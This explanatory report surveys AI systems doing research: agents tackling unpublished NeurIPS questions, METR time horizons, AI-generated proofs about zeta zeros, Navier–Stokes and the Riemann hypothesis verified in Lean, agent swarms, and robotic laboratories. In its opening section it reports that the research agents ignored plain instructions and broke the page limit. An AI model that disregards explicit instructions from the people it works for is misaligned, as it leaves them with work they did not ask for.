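Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question of a good paper that its authors had not yet made public, then asked those authors to review what the agent produced. This test doesn't depend on anonymous reviewers or a fixed score. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing the model's internal weights. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The goal was to detect when the model's accuracy drops on new data, before anyone knows the right answers, by exploiting something particular to this type of model. For each question, the agent had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to spend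 on its language model (Claude Opus 4.8), further credit for running experiments, and access to the open web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. The agents did not get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to.

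The original authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the one on TabPFN 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the first, found the choice of experiments "bizarre" and thought the traits looked hand-picked. He also said the writing was so hedged that he could hardly tell what the agent had found. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected mainly to its logic. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". The agent offered a different alarm that beat two existing methods on artificial data, but on real data its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5.

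The logs show that the agents started with good hypotheses, which both reviewers said resembled their own early ideas, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them quickly. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never resumed the search, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents finished with over half of their language-model budget unspent.

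Each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as Africa and Nguyen, along with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but dull. They also ignored plain instructions, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

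Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN study with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset with real changes in it. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

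Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, which they disclose. The agents also had to submit something, whereas a researcher with no result after six days would normally write nothing. But none of this explains why an agent would stop exploring after five hours or leave half its budget unspent. More time might not have helped, since the agents didn't use what they had. The main uncertainty is how long the result will hold, since it comes from two models from mid-2026. The team plans to repeat the test with newer ones.

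These agents behaved like very capable research engineers who needed a supervisor. A good supervisor would probably have told the TabPFN agent on the first evening that six quick failures did not prove the task impossible. Their need for supervision puts them at level 2 on King's scale for research of this quality, even though they could complete the whole research loop alone.

### How long a task AI can finish

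METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has a measure that helps to compare these results over time. It has a collection of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. Skilled people do the tasks and METR records how long they take, or estimates the time where it has no recording. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person a time *t*:

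success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty by the hours a human would need, and the AI may need far less time.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour |
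| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction in March lowered the recent ones by up to 20%. In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. The UK government's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. Lu and colleagues cite an older doubling time of seven months when they argue that The AI Scientist's trouble with coding and debugging may soon disappear.

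METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks are that long. Once a model completes most of the long ones, the task length at which its estimated success rate is 50% depends on a handful of results or lies beyond the longest task. Passing or failing a few more tasks can then change the estimate by many hours.

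A 16-hour horizon is compatible with the failures Kirgis and colleagues found. METR specifies what counts as success in each task and checks it with a program. The agents in the six-day runs handled that kind of work well but failed at deciding what would count as an answer and when to start again. Automatically scored tasks do not test those decisions.

### From hours to months

A simple model of long projects assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work. The chance of success then halves with each additional 16 hours, for an agent whose 50% horizon is 16 hours. Its 80% horizon would be

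16 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 5.2 hours.

METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The simple model predicts 87% success at that length, so it overstates Claude's reliability on shorter tasks. The gap may be wider, since 16 hours is a lower bound.

For longer projects, the simple model instead underestimates the success rate. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, or ten periods of 16, so the model gives a success rate of 0.5^10, roughly one in a thousand. A three-month project of 500 hours would succeed about once in 2.5 billion attempts. The curve that fits both of METR's figures for Mythos, with *b* ≈ 0.84 if the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, gives about 13% for the month and 5% for the three months. This curve is flatter, presumably because length is only part of what makes a task hard. Mythos fails some short tasks for other reasons and completes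 some long ones.

Neither set of figures is a good forecast, because both go far beyond the tasks METR has tested. They do show how much depends on whether a mistake ruins the whole project. Suppose the month-long project is divided into ten stages of 16 hours, each with a 50% chance of success, and a reliable check catches every failure before the next stage begins. The agent then needs two attempts per stage on average, or twenty in all. The project takes twice the work but almost always succeeds, whereas without the checks it would fail 999 times in a thousand.

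Forecasters who extend METR's trend to months-long projects in effect assume that agents will either make fewer fatal mistakes or get better at catching them. The agents in the six-day runs already caught crashes and bugs. When a line of research was unpromising, the AI reviewer gave them some warning by repeatedly rejecting their drafts, but they didn't go back and redo the stage that had failed. It's also unclear how reliable the reviewer was, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

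## Mathematics, where a computer can check the result

The agents in the six-day runs had no reliable way to find out that a line of research had failed. In mathematics they could have had one, because a proof assistant can check a formal proof, and the work needs no laboratory. A checker lets an agent build on its earlier results without carrying errors forward, although real proofs don't divide into stages as neatly as the month-long project in the calculation above.

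### What Lean checks

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first writes the claim in Lean's language, with a definition of "even" (a number is even if it equals 2 times some whole number). They then write the proof in steps. The two numbers are 2*j* and 2*k*, where *j* and *k* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2*j* + 2*k*, which equals 2(*j* + *k*), and that fits the definition. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions, or theorems already proved. Many of these definitions and theorems come from Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean.

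The kernel is software and can have bugs, so programmers have written several kernels independently. According to slides from the Lean project (Lean, 2026), disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. A proof can also be incomplete. In Lean, "sorry" marks a step the writer hasn't proved, and an axiom is a claim the writer asks Lean to accept without proof. Anyone can have Lean list the ones a theorem depends on.

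None of this establishes that the formal statement at the top of the file is the claim people care about. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 when both are natural numbers. A statement about differences can therefore look right but mean something else in Lean, and it can be much easier to prove. An impossible assumption is worse, because anything follows from it. The kernel correctly accepts such proofs because each step is valid, so somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the mathematical claim.

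The results OpenAI released in October included work on Calderón's problem, which asks whether electrical measurements on the surface of a body determine how well its interior conducts. According to *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026), OpenAI's published Lean proof in this area shows that the measurements can fail to do so when the conductivity varies very irregularly. It doesn't cover the theorem that the measurements do suffice, in a suitable sense, for smooth materials that conduct better in some directions than others. A reader who saw "Calderón" and "verified in Lean" could easily credit the check to the wrong theorem. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool for auditing how well a paper matches its Lean code.

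### August: two-thirds of the zeros

Three of the main results of 2026 concern the Riemann zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1 it is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and mathematicians extend it to almost all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every zero of this function, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers, has real part ½. These points form the critical line.

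The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from a smooth estimate. According to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, there are 78,498 primes below one million and Gauss's formula gives about 78,627, an error of 129. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for primes below *x* never grows much faster than √*x*, which is 1,000 at one million.

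Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that in August an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to the model. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it did prove that more than 66% of the zeros in question lie on the critical line and are simple, meaning not repeated. The best earlier results were about 42% for zeros on the line and about 41% for those that are also simple.

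Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents that it had started itself, and wrote roughly 31 million tokens, or some 23 million words. Human mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, reviewers examined specific gaps, and the proof was formalized in Lean. A later proof reached the same bound by a different method. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) lists it as a September preprint by Lamzouri. This second proof is strong confirmation of the bound that doesn't depend on trusting Lean.

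By October, *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) had raised the figure to 67.35%. Its Lean code also shows that a result can be only partly checked in Lean. Two of its statements each depend on an extra axiom tied to a large computer search, and some of the numerical work was done outside Lean, in other software with rigorous error bounds. The paper discloses all this.

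The employee chose the hypothesis, but Claude ended up answering a related question that nobody had asked it. This is a modest example of research taste, since a large part of what mathematicians do is recognise when a problem is out of reach and a related one is within reach.

### September: fluids that blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Whether their solutions always stay smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*, the mathematician Alain Connes called the problems "totally inaccessible to computers" when the institute announced the prizes in 2000.

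On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents, all running an internal model, had taken 88 hours to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive the fluid to a singularity, where some quantity in the solution becomes infinite and the equations stop describing the flow. Translating the proof into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, took another 17 hours. The proof addresses the versions of the Clay problem with an outside force, but most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without one.

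The run used about 130 billion output tokens. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and about ten million dollars for it, while ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives a reported cost of $15 million. Either amount could pay many mathematicians, but they probably couldn't produce a proof in 88 hours.

Three days after the announcement, the Clay Institute said that the problem "has apparently been settled", but that it would take its time to evaluate the result and decide on credit. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. In late September, human reviewers had not finished checking the 166-page report, including whether the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim. The first two papers to study the construction took it as stated without checking the proof. According to UA.News' *Clay Institute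 has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, people had still not verified the proof in December as confidently as they had the later Riemann proof.

The origin of the ideas is in dispute. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way of making fluid equations blow up under an irregular force. Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working in a personal capacity, spent about a year extending it to smooth forces with the help of Claude and Codex, OpenAI's agent. They had results for two related systems of equations in August and posted them at almost the same time as OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, pressed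 him to drop Alpöge as a co-author, an allegation Bubeck called "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

The dispute affects how autonomous the work appears, as well as who gets credit. Knowing that a particular approach is about to work saves a great deal of searching, even if the details are unknown. If OpenAI's agents had such a hint, people supplied part of the most valuable step, choosing the approach. Otherwise, the agents chose it from the published literature, as a human team would.

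### October: 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Many came with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned the rest could contain errors. The manuscripts mostly address problems that mathematicians had already posed, so people had in effect chosen the questions. It's harder to generalise about how much people steered the model, because at least one prominent result, a case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry, did not follow OpenAI's standard procedure.

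The best-known manuscript proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It shows that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above ⅞. Earlier results excluded zeros only from a region that narrows farther up the complex plane. The new bound keeps the error in estimating the number of primes up to *x* below roughly *x*^⅞, compared with *x*^½ under the full hypothesis. For *x* equal to a trillion, those powers are about 32 billion and one million. This gap explains why Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, could call quasi-Riemann "a colossal shock" and still find the full proof far more shocking when it came.

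Other mathematicians soon began to check and extend these results. Alex Kontorovich wrote a direct Lean proof of a zero-free half-plane with the slightly weaker bound of 11/12, which OpenAI had also published. Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam extended a bound on the complexity of matrix multiplication from the complex numbers to arbitrary fields. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) builds on the ⅞ result and cites a separate note in which OpenAI explains what its Lean code covers. Extensions are a useful sign because people who build on a theorem tend to find any errors in it. But these extensions cover a small and probably unrepresentative part of the 722 manuscripts.

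### November: the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge began serious work on the full hypothesis with Claude on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The breakthrough came on 15 November. On 20 November he published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no proof in ordinary mathematical prose.

The argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a similar problem in a simpler setting. A polynomial of degree *D* that isn't zero everywhere has at most *D* zeros, if a zero of multiplicity *m* counts *m* times. If it has *N* zeros, each of multiplicity *m*, then

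*N* × *m* ≤ *D*, so *N* ≤ *D*/*m*.

The polynomial (*x* − 1)²(*x* − 2)², for instance, has degree 4 and two zeros of multiplicity 2. To show there are few points of some kind, one can therefore build a low-degree polynomial with a zero of high multiplicity at each. But multiplicity comes from calculus, and whole numbers can't be differentiated.

Alpöge says in the announcement, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he steered the work towards combining two ideas that succeeded in a simplified setting. A chain of theta lifts, which are transformations between families of highly symmetric functions, substitutes for multiplicity. Claude proposed a chain of √*X* links for a sum over the primes up to *X*. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has broken the core argument into 15 steps. According to Root.cz's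 *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. Those properties conflict because a nonzero whole number divisible by a million can't be smaller than a million.

Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out. He says he chose the problem and the general approach, and his account suggests that Claude supplied much of what made the approach work.

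This result was checked much more thoroughly than any earlier AI result. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed a declaration that both the statement and the proof of the hypothesis are correct. Checkers could compare the statement with an earlier one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib well before there was a proof, so that version could not have been written to fit the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of further checks.

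| Possible fault | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| The theorem isn't really the Riemann hypothesis | Two independent tools matched it to Mathlib's statement |
| The proof leaves a gap or assumes the answer | Sutherland found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms |
| One kernel has a bug | Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof |
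| Lean's own logic has a flaw | They also used con-leche and con-ron, two checkers whose makers have formally proved, taking set theory for granted, that neither can accept a false proof |
| The files contain malicious code | The checkers ran on an inert export of the proof, and a rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of it |

(International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the matching of statements, Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the certificate on the checkers, and Mint (2026) reports the inert export. The rebuild is in ENTER.CO's account.)

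It is hard to see how a serious error could get through all of these checks, but they don't show why the proof works. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) distinguishes between formalising a proof to illuminate the argument and formalising it to obtain code that verifies the final statement. Alpöge's release provided only the verifying code.

### What has happened to the proof since

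According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said on 23 November that the written version of more than 250,000 pages, which many newspapers had reported, was a joke. The Lean code was real but bloated. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument needs only 6.6% of it, while the rest builds the necessary tools, many of which Mathlib lacked. Outsiders who tried to delete unused code could remove only about 8%, and their trimmed version didn't compile.

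On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and people gave direction and advice. Some of the shortening came from replacing roundabout arguments with new ones. Rubinstein and Sutherland checked the result independently and found no errors. No mathematician had read it from beginning to end when it came out. Rubinstein's 265-page explanation, written with AI help, still had gaps, and no human has fully reviewed two other expositions of more than 1,000 pages each.

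The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions that track how primes are divided among patterns such as the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. The joint certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, but Sutherland's checks also cover the generalised one. The evidence for it is therefore strong, though presumably fewer people have compared its formal statement with the usual one. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to some Dedekind zeta functions, another family. That proof relies on three extra axioms that stand for published theorems, and it remains provisional until someone confirms that the axioms match those theorems.

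Alessandro Masullo had worked for almost 12 years, without AI, on a broader version of the hypothesis. His 940-page draft appeared online a few hours after Alpöge's announcement. Within about eight hours, people using AI models had reported problems in it. The draft is also unfinished. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, page 522 contains a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. The draft is a research programme that may yet succeed, and some reports wrongly presented it as a second proof.

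The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize for the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says those rules require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. In early December no journal had published a full account that people could read, so an award before the end of 2028 looks unlikely even if the institute accepts the use of AI.

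### Two out of 68

Announcements are a poor guide to how often AI succeeds, because companies announce what worked. Testing models on a fixed set of problems with a fixed budget gives a success rate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has done this with its FrontierMath Erdős set, and the best model solved 2 of the 68 problems.

That is about 3%, and with so few successes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. Even at 3%, a laboratory that tried 10,000 problems of similar difficulty would solve about 300. OpenAI's internal model probably did better than that, since it had more computing power and may have been more capable, but without a list of its failures, nobody outside the company can tell how much of its output reflects ability rather than the number of attempts.

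The Erdős run is also a poor guide to what AI can do with a large budget, since nobody would expect a fixed-budget test to find a proof that took 130 billion tokens. It is better evidence that a mathematician with an ordinary subscription will usually get nothing from setting a model on a hard problem of her choice. Solving such problems is easier than solving a Millennium problem, but it is the ability that matters for the majority reading, in which machines produce most new results in most fields.

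### Swarms without ideas from people

Gusev and Bernal Neira, two researchers at Purdue University, tested how much ordinary research agents could do if nobody supplied any scientific ideas. They call a large group of agents a swarm, and they used coding agents that anyone can buy. Their procedure was simple:

1. They described a topic or a whole field, with enough context for the agents to start.
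2. They provided papers and computing tools, and permission to get more.
3. They told the agents to make real, correct and useful progress, and not to stop.
4. A fresh agent, which had not produced the result, reviewed each one.
5. The agents wrote up the results and verified them by proof or computation where they could.

Within weeks the swarms had produced research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. In a sixth area they proposed laboratory experiments, which remain untested. The subjects included thermodynamics and catalysis, so the output extends well beyond pure mathematics. Some of it came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been publicly available for almost two months.

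The two researchers have reviewed only part of this collection and found no major scientific error in that part. Lean or a similar tool has checked some of the results. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months, and say that some of the remaining results may be wrong or already known. How much their review shows about the rest depends on how many results they checked and how they chose them. For example, if someone checked 30 results at random and found no major error, up to about 10% of the whole collection could still contain one. Results that are easy to check may also be more reliable than the rest.

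The swarms appear to have had more freedom than any of the systems behind the famous results. People set the scope, and the agents chose the questions. The researchers describe the output as mostly the kind of incremental advance that makes up most of a working scientist's publications. If these results hold up, that makes them more relevant to the majority reading than one spectacular proof.

When agents can produce in weeks what takes months to review, review becomes the bottleneck, and running more agents mainly lengthens the queue. Terence Tao has argued that mathematics is already shifting from finding arguments to verifying them, explaining them and getting the community to accept them. In a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, 46% of those who work faster thanks to AI said they use over a quarter of the time they gain to check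 its output. Many of them presumably still save time overall, but they are using AI as an assistant and know what they asked for. Someone who receives a thousand results she never requested has to work out what each one claims, whether it is new and whether it matters before she can use it.

Proof assistants shorten only part of that work. They can filter out invalid proofs, but they accept a valid proof of a trivial or well-known theorem as readily as a proof of an important one. Computers certified even the most famous proof of the year in a day, but mathematicians still have months or years of work to understand it.

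### How far the method reaches

The four cases divide the research loop differently between people and machines.

| | Zeta zeros | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis | Swarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | An employee chose it, and Claude settled on a related one | OpenAI took it from a list of 2000 | Alpöge chose it | People set the scope, agents chose within it |
| Approach | Claude | Agents, by OpenAI's account | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | Agents |
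| Checking | Mathematicians and Lean | Lean, with human review incomplete | Lean and other checkers, which outside mathematicians ran | Other agents, formal proof for some results, people for a part |

The swarms and the August run come closest to level 4 on King's scale. The November proof is the greater achievement, but it had more human steering and fits level 2 better. Together, these results come close to meeting the narrow reading in number theory, where an AI system has produced a major theorem from a vague request with no mathematical guidance. They fall slightly short because Claude started from a question that mathematicians had considered important since 1859, and people did much of the checking and condensing.

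Mathematics has unusually many precise, famous, unsolved questions, so a system can do important work without deciding what is important. Most sciences have broad aims, such as curing a disease, and much of the skill lies in turning an aim into a question that a study can answer.

The harder obstacle is that few scientific claims can be checked the way a theorem can. A formal proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and in an empirical science the assumptions are usually what is in doubt. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to generalise to "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, they should reach software early, because a program with an exact specification is close to a theorem. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check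 new results* notes that Lean began as a tool for verifying programs.

If the Navier–Stokes proof is right, a certain force makes a quantity in the equations infinite. No quantity in a real river becomes infinite, so the proof would show a limit to how well the equations describe water. Someone has to measure water near that limit to find out how it behaves. Similarly, an agent in one of the swarms can check its algebra overnight, but it can't learn whether a laboratory experiment it proposes works until someone runs it.

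## Laboratory experiments and the time they take

Adam, the robot scientist that King's group put into service at the end of 2005, is one of the few machines that have been able to run the experiments they proposed.

### Adam's work on yeast

Adam studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions and that each one needs an enzyme, a protein that speeds it up. For some of these enzymes, nobody knew which gene carried the instructions. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* calls them "locally orphan enzymes". Adam looked for the missing genes in five steps:

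1. **Model.** Adam had a logical model of yeast metabolism, which recorded the reactions that turn one substance into another, with their enzymes and genes where biologists knew them. From this it could deduce, for example, that a strain without a certain gene couldn't make a certain amino acid and would need it in its food.
2. **Hypotheses.** It used a database of known genes and enzymes, together with standard software for comparing sequences, to find yeast genes that looked as if they might encode the orphan enzyme. Each match became a competing hypothesis.
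3. **Choice of experiment.** It chose experiments so as to keep down the total cost of identifying all the genes. A cheap experiment is a waste of money if every hypothesis predicts the same result.
4. **Test.** Robotic arms took yeast strains from a freezer and moved them between incubators and instruments that measured their growth, with and without added nutrients. *Representation of research hypotheses* gives Adam's capacity as about 1,000 new experiments and more than 200,000 observations a day.
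5. **Revision.** Adam changed the probability of each hypothesis to fit the results and chose again.

Suppose Adam assigns a 50% probability to the hypothesis that gene A encodes the enzyme. A strain without gene A has an 80% chance of growing slowly if the hypothesis is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. Slow growth then raises the probability to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or 89%. Normal growth lowers it to 18% rather than zero because another gene may do the same job, which is one reason such genes are hard to find.

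King and colleagues reported in 2004 that an early version of the system, by choosing its experiments carefully, spent about a third as much as a strategy of always running the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as random choice. In 2009 they reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes and found support for 12 of the hypotheses. The team confirmed some of the conclusions by hand, using purified proteins.

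While the loop ran, people only maintained the equipment and restocked supplies, according to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*. Beforehand, they had built the model, obtained the strains and decided that Adam would measure growth. Adam couldn't test a hypothesis that predicted no difference in growth, or state one about anything its model left out.

### Eve and the self-driving laboratories

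Eve, the group's drug-screening robot, tested some of the compounds in a collection, learned which chemical structures tended to work, and used that to choose the next compounds. It found candidates against *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria. *Genesis* (2024), a paper from the same group, reports that in an economic model, finding candidates cost less with Eve's method than with standard screening, which tests the whole collection. A candidate still needs much more testing and development before it can become a medicine.

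Eve worked without explicit hypotheses about why a compound might succeed, and most self-driving laboratories since have worked the same way. Many use Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts the result of every untried combination of settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The algorithm then picks combinations that look promising or whose predictions are very uncertain, the robots test them, and the model updates its predictions.

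Automating experiments can save a lot of work. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the field, describes a 2021 system that optimised an enzyme test after trying only 7% of the possible combinations. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe another system, a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day, and made a light-driven catalyst six times as effective. A 2022 system that looked for the best way to grow retinal cells tested 143 conditions in 111 days, little more than one a day. The cells needed weeks to develop, so a faster algorithm would hardly have shortened the process.

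| System | What it looked for | What people fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | Genes for orphan enzymes in yeast | The model of metabolism, the strains, the type of experiment |
| Eve | Compounds that might become drugs | The compounds, the targets, the screening tests |
| Mobile robot | A better light-driven catalyst | The ingredients, the measure of success |
| Retinal-cell robot | Better conditions for growing the cells | The procedure, the settings it could vary, the score |
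| SAMPLE | Improved proteins | The range of designs it could explore |

All five are at about level 3 on King's scale.

### What A-Lab made

A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Its targets came from computer predictions of which compounds should be stable. Software trained on published recipes proposes ingredients and temperatures, and robots mix the powders, heat them in furnaces and X-ray the product. The way a crystal scatters X-rays depends on how its atoms are arranged, so other software identifies the product from the scattering pattern. If the product contains too little of the target compound, an algorithm changes the recipe.

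In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and they described the compounds as new. Leeman and colleagues examined each product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none was a new material.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the metal atoms in the new materials are ordered. A predicted crystal may have two metals, each with its own fixed positions. In a furnace, the two metals often share the same positions at random, and the result may be a disordered material that chemists already know. The ordered and disordered materials can have very similar X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. They also found that the automated analysis of the X-ray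 patterns was unreliable. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but he defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

A-Lab demonstrated that robots can mix, heat and measure powders for weeks. The evidence that it discovered new materials is much weaker. The targets it received left out disorder, and the software that judged its products could mistake a disordered material for the target. Running it autonomously for longer would have produced more of the same errors. A-Lab had no equivalent of the proof assistants that reject bad steps in mathematics, and chemists found its errors by examining the data.

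### Language models and the laboratory

Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, covers more of the loop than Co-Scientist because it also analyses the experimental results. Two of its agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses data. Its main test was dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The preprint, *Robin* (2025), and the later *Nature* paper by Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe the work, which went roughly as follows:

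1. People named the disease and asked for new treatments.
2. Robin read about its causes and proposed helping the cells behind the retina to clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis. It also proposed a way to measure this in a dish.
3. It listed drugs that might help, and a language model ranked them in a tournament.
4. People tested drugs from the list on cells.
5. Finch analysed the measurements. A type of drug called a ROCK inhibitor looked promising, and Robin suggested an experiment to find out which genes it affected. People ran it, and the results pointed to *ABCA1*, a gene involved in moving fats out of cells.
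6. Robin used the results to propose more drugs. The best of those tested was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

Human analysts working from the same raw data reached the same conclusions as Finch, according to Clinical Laboratory International. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) add that the published version includes a check in primary human cells, which come directly from human tissue. This is good evidence that ripasudil affects the cells. Only testing it in patients can show whether it helps them see.

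The idea was a modest step. Other researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, in which blood vessels leak. Robin's creators say they were the first to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on phagocytosis. They also told The Scientist, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that the result was not a "move-37" moment, referring to AlphaGo's famous move. Robin is at level 2 because people carried out every experiment.

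In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory and asked it to make a protein more cheaply in a cell-free mixture, which contains the working parts of cells but no living cells. GPT-5 designed mixtures, and a program rejected any that the robots couldn't prepare. The robots made and measured the rest, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. In six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of making the protein fell to 40% below that of the previous best method.

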